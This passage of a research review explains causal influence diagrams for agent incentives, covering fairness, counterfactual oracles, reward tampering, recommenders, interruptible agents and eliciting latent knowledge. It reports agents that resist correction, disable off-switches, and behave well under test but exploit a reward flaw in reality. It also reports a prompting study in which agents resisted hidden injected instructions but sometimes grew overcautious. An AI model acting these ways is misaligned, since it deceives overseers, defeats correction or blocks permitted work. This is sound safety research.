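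A diagram can also permit an observation incentive without a response incentive. If the university hides the high school from the predictor, no path leads from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. But race would now be informative, so the diagram permits an observation incentive for it. If the predictor later gained access to an unexpected correlate of race, it could use it and become unfair. Hiding the high school also removes the predictor's only useful input. Gender, the one input left, has no bearing on grades in this example, so the most accurate predictor predicts the same grade for every applicant.

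In 2020, Carey and colleagues suggested combining the tests, so that a system has an unfair incentive only if the same attribute has both an observation incentive and a response incentive. They illustrated this with a system that predicts car accidents from an applicant's marital status and address. They assumed that race affects where people live, and that address affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many occur. In their example, age affects accidents but not the system's inputs. Race then has only a response incentive and age has only an observation incentive, so the system passes the combined test. This seems too lenient, since the system would rate people of one race as riskier merely because more of the accidents in their neighbourhoods are recorded. The 2021 theorem ties counterfactual fairness to the response incentive alone.

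That does not settle which notion of fairness is right. Critics of counterfactual fairness argue that some routes from an attribute to a decision are legitimate. A university might say this about department choice. Carey reports that Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues have since found a graphical test for incentives along particular paths in systems with one decision. They also study whether a predictor introduces unfairness, meaning that its predictions differ more between groups than the true outcomes do.

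### Several decisions

The title of the 2019 paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, implied a sequel, but the work on several decisions and several agents appeared under other titles. For several decisions by one agent, the main result is the complete observation test of van Merwijk and colleagues, which applies to chance variables if the agent remembers enough.

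An agent can remember enough even if it forgets an earlier observation that no longer helps with the remaining decisions. Suppose the first observation is relevant only to a reward that the agent has already secured, and the second decision affects only a different reward. The agent can forget that observation without doing any worse, and one can still find its best policy by solving the last decision first and working backwards. This procedure can fail if two decisions affect the same reward and neither is made with knowledge of the other.

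The definitions of response, instrumental control and impact incentives become ambiguous when an agent makes several decisions, because an incentive at one decision may depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey gives the example of a lock with two dials that opens only at 9 and 9. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the position of the second. If it sets the first dial to 8, the lock stays shut whatever it does with the second. A definition could therefore require the incentive to exist for all policies at the other decisions or only for some, and it could consider all policies or only optimal ones.

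The single-decision tests can still rule out all of these versions. A modeller turns every decision except one into a chance node and applies the test. Because the test covers every possible rule for those chance nodes, it covers any policy the agent follows at its other decisions. The modeller can instead treat the agent's whole policy as one large decision, but then, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the modeller can no longer tell which individual decision has the incentive.

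### Agents that adapt to one another

With several agents, holding the others' policies fixed can misstate the value of information to one of them. Suppose a car is worth either 0 or 4 to its seller, with equal chance, and always worth 1 more to a buyer. The price is fixed at 2.5 and neither knows the car's quality. The buyer expects a car worth 3 and accepts, so the seller gains 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 on average. If the seller could inspect the car and the buyer still accepted, the seller would sell only when the car was worth 0 to them and gain 1.25 on average. But a buyer who knew about the inspection would refuse, and the seller would gain nothing. The value of the information to the seller is therefore +0.75 if the buyer's policy stays fixed and −0.5 if the buyer adapts.

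To represent such situations, Hammond, Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, used diagrams that assign each decision and utility to a particular agent. An optimal policy is no longer well defined for one agent alone, so they looked for equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Hammond, Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, extended these diagrams to causal questions. They distinguished changes that agents know about when they choose their policies from changes made afterwards. In the car example, the buyer refuses only if the inspection is a change of the first kind. Response incentives concern the second kind, so it makes sense to define them with policies held fixed. The other incentives involve changes that real agents might well adapt to.

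The single-decision test can miss an incentive in the actor-critic case. Kenton and colleagues argued that the actor and the critic are both agents, but the test still misses the incentive when the diagram includes both. The actor's utility is the score that the critic gives its action, and the critic's utility depends on how closely its scores match the actual reward. The actor's action changes the state of the world and so the reward, but this path ends at the critic's utility, not the actor's. The critic's decision affects the scores but not the state. Under the test, therefore, neither agent has an instrumental control incentive on the state.

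Yet the actor behaves as though it had one. Suppose action A leads to a state with reward 1 and action B to a state with reward 0. The critic learns to score them 1 and 0, so the actor chooses A. If someone swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic learns the new scores and the actor switches to B. The actor keeps choosing the action that leads to the rewarding state because the critic's scoring rule adapts to the world. If that rule were held fixed, as the single-decision test assumes, the actor would still choose A after the swap.

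Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, resolve the case by treating the actor and critic together as one agent. They prove that, for a single-step problem, a simpler diagram with one reward-maximising agent correctly predicts what the pair will do, including after changes to how the system works. In that diagram the path runs from action to state to reward, so the ordinary test identifies the missing incentive.

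However, merging agents is not always justified. Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on pollution levels. They tried to predict the results by modelling each country as a single agent. The prediction error was 88.6% smaller than that of a baseline that ignored changes in citizens' preferences when countries adopted the median vote, but 9.3% larger when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

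There is still no general incentive test for several agents. Carey expects such a test to rule out some incentives that the single-agent tests permit, because assuming that the other agents are rational limits how they can behave. Carey also expects it to permit some incentives that the single-agent tests rule out, because if the other agents observe an agent's policy and respond to it, the policy can have effects along paths that the diagram does not show.

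## Using the diagrams on AI safety problems

AI safety researchers have mostly used the single-decision tests to redesign systems. They look for a directed path from a system's decision, through something the system should leave alone, to its reward. Then they ask which arrow on the path a designer could remove. A designer can rarely stop a system from affecting the world, so they usually change what the system is rewarded for.

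### Answers that make themselves true

Suppose a question-answering system earns reward for correct predictions. If investors trust the system, its forecast that a bank will fail may cause the bank to fail. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues draw this as a path from the answer, through the state of the world, to the reward.

They analyse the counterfactual oracle, a remedy that the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017. After someone submits a question, a coin flip selects one of two modes. In read mode, people see the answer and the reward is always 0, which removes the arrows into the reward. In reward mode, nobody sees the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world. Once the correct answer is known, a machine gives a reward of 1 if the oracle was right and −1 if it was wrong.

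To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the bank fails with probability 0.97 if people read a forecast of failure and 0.1 otherwise. An ordinary system scores 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 on average by forecasting failure and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by forecasting survival, so it forecasts failure. The oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads. It averages −0.8 by forecasting failure and 0.8 by forecasting survival, so it forecasts survival, however rarely the coin selects reward mode.

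This works only if the system cannot detect which mode it is in, because in read mode a wrong answer does not lower its reward. The modeller also has to draw the two modes as separate diagrams. A single diagram with a node for the coin would contain both arrows, and the test would flag an incentive the system lacks.

Everitt and colleagues mention no drawbacks, but two follow from the design. First, nobody can use the answers that the system learns from, at least until the truth is known. Second, the system predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, so the answers that people do read can turn out wrong. For example, if drivers read that a road will be empty, they may all take it and fill it.

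### Agents that change their own reward

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards that a program computes. A capable agent might rewrite the program, or influence the people who correct it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this reward function tampering and illustrate it with a small grid world.

The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially gives +1 per rock and −1 per diamond. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares each switch one of the values between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both values to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. In the diagram, the path that explains this behavior runs from the agent's action through the later reward function to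 the reward.

One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007, is current-reward-function optimisation. At each step the agent evaluates possible futures with its current reward function, which removes the arrow from later reward functions to the reward. But a second path remains, because the later function will govern the agent's later actions, and these affect the states that the current function evaluates. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to preserve its current function. Designers can remove the second path by making the agent plan as if its current function would govern all its later actions.

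The other remedy, uninfluenceable learning, ties the reward to something the agent cannot alter. In one version, this is the user's real intention, which the agent never sees and has to infer from what the user does. In another, it is the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there.

| Design | Behaviour in the grid world | Main drawback |
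|---|---|---|
| Current function, foreseeing changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Resists correction |
| Current function, ignoring changes | Accepts correction and gathers diamonds | Neither prepares for corrections nor protects the function from accidents |
| Inferred intention | Goes straight to the user, then gathers diamonds | Designers must specify how the user's behaviour reveals the intention |
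| Function under a safe policy | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds | Ignores real corrections that the safe policy would not have led to |

The second design succeeds here partly because of the layout. An agent indifferent to correction has no reason to seek it, so it could go on collecting rocks if the user stood far from its route. It may also spend a long time moving rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out after a correction.

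Agents of the last two kinds do plan for corrections, and their only remaining incentive is to learn more about what the user wants. That is usually welcome, though Everitt and colleagues point out that it could include interrogating the user by force. A worse problem is that these agents may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative if the designers have misdescribed how the user's behaviour relates to the user's intention. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest a combination, in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself. The user could then replace a faulty learning process, and the agent would have no incentive to resist.

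These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption fails if, for example, others can read the function and cooperate only with agents whose goals they like. The agent could then gain by changing its reward function.

An agent can also falsify the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. In a variant of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that knows the pictures are fake then gains nothing from them. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, even though their format may change as the agent keeps learning.

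### Recommenders and the user's opinions

When a recommender earns reward for clicks, the diagram has a path from the posts it shows, through the user's opinions, to the clicks. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender instead for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts can still change opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward.

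Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar designs, gives an example of what this achieves. A recommender picks a sequence of five links, and the user leaves at the first one they do not click. The user clicks each link to a cat post with probability 0.5. The first panda link gets a click with probability only 0.4, but reading about pandas makes the user so fond of them that they click all the later panda links. Five cat links bring

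0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

expected clicks, and five panda links bring 0.4 × 5 = 2. An ordinary recommender therefore shows pandas. The redesigned one assumes that the user's taste stays as it was, so it values the pandas at 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66 and shows cats.

For this to work, the predictions must leave out the effect of changed opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest training the predictor on users who have each seen only one post. Holtman replies that this would leave far less training data, which might make the recommender much worse. Holtman also notes that if every available post changes opinions, opinions will change whichever one the system chooses.

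Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a more serious objection in 2021. In their example, a mobile game picks opponents for new players and tries to sell them weapons. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. A player who loses to a strong opponent wielding the mace comes to overrate it and buys one. To remove the incentive to arrange such losses, the designers reward the game's system for the purchases it predicts the player would make if their opinion of the weapons had not changed.

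However, losing to the mace also teaches the player how to use one. In the system's data, the players who know how to use a mace are exactly the players who overrate it, so the system cannot tell from the data which of the two leads to the purchase. Suppose the sword costs 5 and the mace 20. If the system's predictor relies on opinion, it predicts a sale of 5 after either match, because opinion is held fixed, and the system gains nothing by arranging a match against the mace. If the predictor relies on knowledge, it predicts a sale of 20 after a match against the mace, and the system goes on arranging such matches. Both predictors fit all the past sales. A few unusual players might distinguish them, such as an artist who never overrates the mace but buys it for its looks, but the system would then generalize from the artist to everyone.

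Everitt agreed that side effects remain possible without a control incentive. The 2021 paper added "instrumental" to the term for this reason. Armstrong answered that the problem is worse than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt conceded that there might be subtleties.

Armstrong's answer seems right. The theorem still holds for a system that knows what causes purchases, but a system that learns from past sales may get the causes wrong, and the diagram doesn't show this error. Holtman suggested also holding fixed the player's knowledge, and then any other variables that carry the same information. Each addition makes the system worse at selling, and Holtman noted that choosing opponents at random would be easier.

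### Ignoring effects through delicate variables

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the recommender redesign. They call part of the world, such as political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. An ordinary agent chooses the action *a* that maximises the expected value of U(a, Z<sub>a</sub>), where Z<sub>a</sub> is the state of the delicate part *Z* after *a*. The new objective is U(a, Z<sub>ā</sub>), where Z<sub>ā</sub> is the state *Z* would have reached after a default action *ā*. This cuts every path from the agent's action to *Z* in the model that the agent optimises. Several of the remedies above, including current-reward-function optimisation, are special cases of this method.

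If the default is the neutral post, the earlier recommender whose clicks were 1 + 2O − D stops polarising, but the one whose clicks were 1 + D keeps polarising because the change of opinion was only a side effect in its case.

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with the new objective, which treats the person's position as delicate, takes the long way. If one action in ten is random, this agent sometimes pushes the person by accident and then takes the short way, because the objective stops it from using the person's position as a means but not from taking advantage of changes it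 did not plan.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people grow more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 runs, the new objective slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it shows people the same topics more often. They conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to do harm, and they know of no way to prove this. In their example of a failure, the content that most interests a user also happens to be radicalising.

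The method also requires an estimate of Z<sub>ā</sub>. When effects unfold over several steps, designers cannot get this estimate from experiments alone and need a simulator or further assumptions about how the delicate part changes.

### Agents that people can interrupt

The predictions about interruption have been tested more directly in experiments. A supervisor may override an agent's actions during training, and the agent might learn to avoid being overridden. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) worked out which learning algorithms would produce agents that do this, and then trained such agents.

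Three of the four algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, but they use different next actions to estimate what follows. Q-learning uses the best available action, Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken, including any override. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, searches for whole policies that collect the most reward, without estimating the value of individual actions.

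Langlois and Everitt draw a diagram of the problem that each algorithm in effect solves. For Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, the diagram has no arrow from the override rule to the agent's actions, so the agent has no incentive to evade overrides. For Empirical Sarsa, the diagram has an arrow to later actions but not to the current one, so the agent may avoid states where its actions would be overridden, for example by disabling an off-switch. For the evolution strategy, the diagram has both arrows, so the agent may also shape its policy to deceive the supervisor.

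In the main experiment, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can complete either task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before a real task, the supervisor tests the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and every run of a given algorithm ended in the same policy.

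They also used two grid worlds from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent can disable its off-switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it can drink whisky, which gives a small reward but makes most of its later actions random. The average rewards in the table follow from the payoffs of the main experiment.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off-switch | Drinks whisky |
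|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

These results all match the predictions. The evolution strategy behaves well when the supervisor is testing it and exploits the flaw when the task is real, which earns more than the 1.8 it would get by completing both tasks properly. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low scores, because they let the supervisor see that the reward is flawed.

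As the whisky column shows, an agent that ignores overrides also ignores damage to its own ability to act. Designers can sometimes make an agent ignore overrides but still take such damage into account. They do this by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment, so that the algorithm learns from the action the agent intended. This is impossible if the override depends on the agent's whole policy, as it does when the supervisor runs a simulation.

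The off-switch result is less certain than the others. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched between strategies during training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. They also describe the two grid-world experiments inconsistently, reporting 15 runs of 100 million steps in one place and 10 runs of 10 million in another.

In a further experiment, the agent chooses among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, but the environment tends to carry out whichever option the agent's policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best option and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst one and averaged 0.55. A fifth algorithm, REINFORCE, split its choices almost evenly between the best two and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt had no prediction for REINFORCE and left its behaviour to future work. This gap is significant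 because REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method, and developers commonly train language models with such methods.

### Honest answers and cautious agents

In the cases so far, a designer removes an arrow, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concerns one that designers would like to add and cannot. They want a system to report what it believes, including about facts they cannot check. But they can reward only answers that an evaluator judges correct, so no arrow runs directly from such a fact to the reward.

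Suppose a system learns to say whether computer code is correct, with an engineer's verdicts as feedback. It might learn to report its own belief or to predict what the engineer would say. The paper proves that if the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system will predict the engineer. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code, both behaviors earn full reward. A training method that does not favor one equally capable system over another may then produce either behavior.

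"Sufficiently capable" means that the system chooses an optimal policy under every change of circumstances considered. The proofs also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question is about the value of one of them. The second theorem does not establish how likely the dishonest outcome is, and it does not cover methods that distinguish the two policies by inspecting the system's internals. The diagrams serve mainly to define terms such as honesty precisely, and the main argument does not use the incentive tests.

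In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language-model agent draw its own diagram before it acts. The agent lists its decisions, its aims and the relevant circumstances as nodes and connects them with arrows. A program checks the diagram for errors such as cycles. The agent then consults the diagram at every step and revises it as it learns more. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward the latest text message, which contains a verification code. The agent asked for consent first when its diagram included a node for privacy violations. When given an ordinary safety prompt instead, it shared the code after noting that it should not share sensitive information.

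Hahm and colleagues tested four models from 2024. With GPT-4o, the method raised the refusal rate for risky phone tasks to 80%, which was 54 percentage points higher than with an existing safety prompt. On 4,050 tests with harmful code, refusals rose from 31% to 47%, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 54% to 42%. The agent also resisted 7 of 10 attempts to mislead it with instructions hidden in messages or posts, up from 1.

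The method roughly tripled the cost of each action, and some agents became too cautious, for instance asking permission to read a text message that the task required them to read. Two of the models also added wrong nodes to their diagrams when they encountered hidden malicious instructions. The agents reason much more with the method, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning and not from the causal structure. The experiments measure whether drawing a diagram makes an agent more careful, not whether the agent has the incentives that a correct diagram would show.
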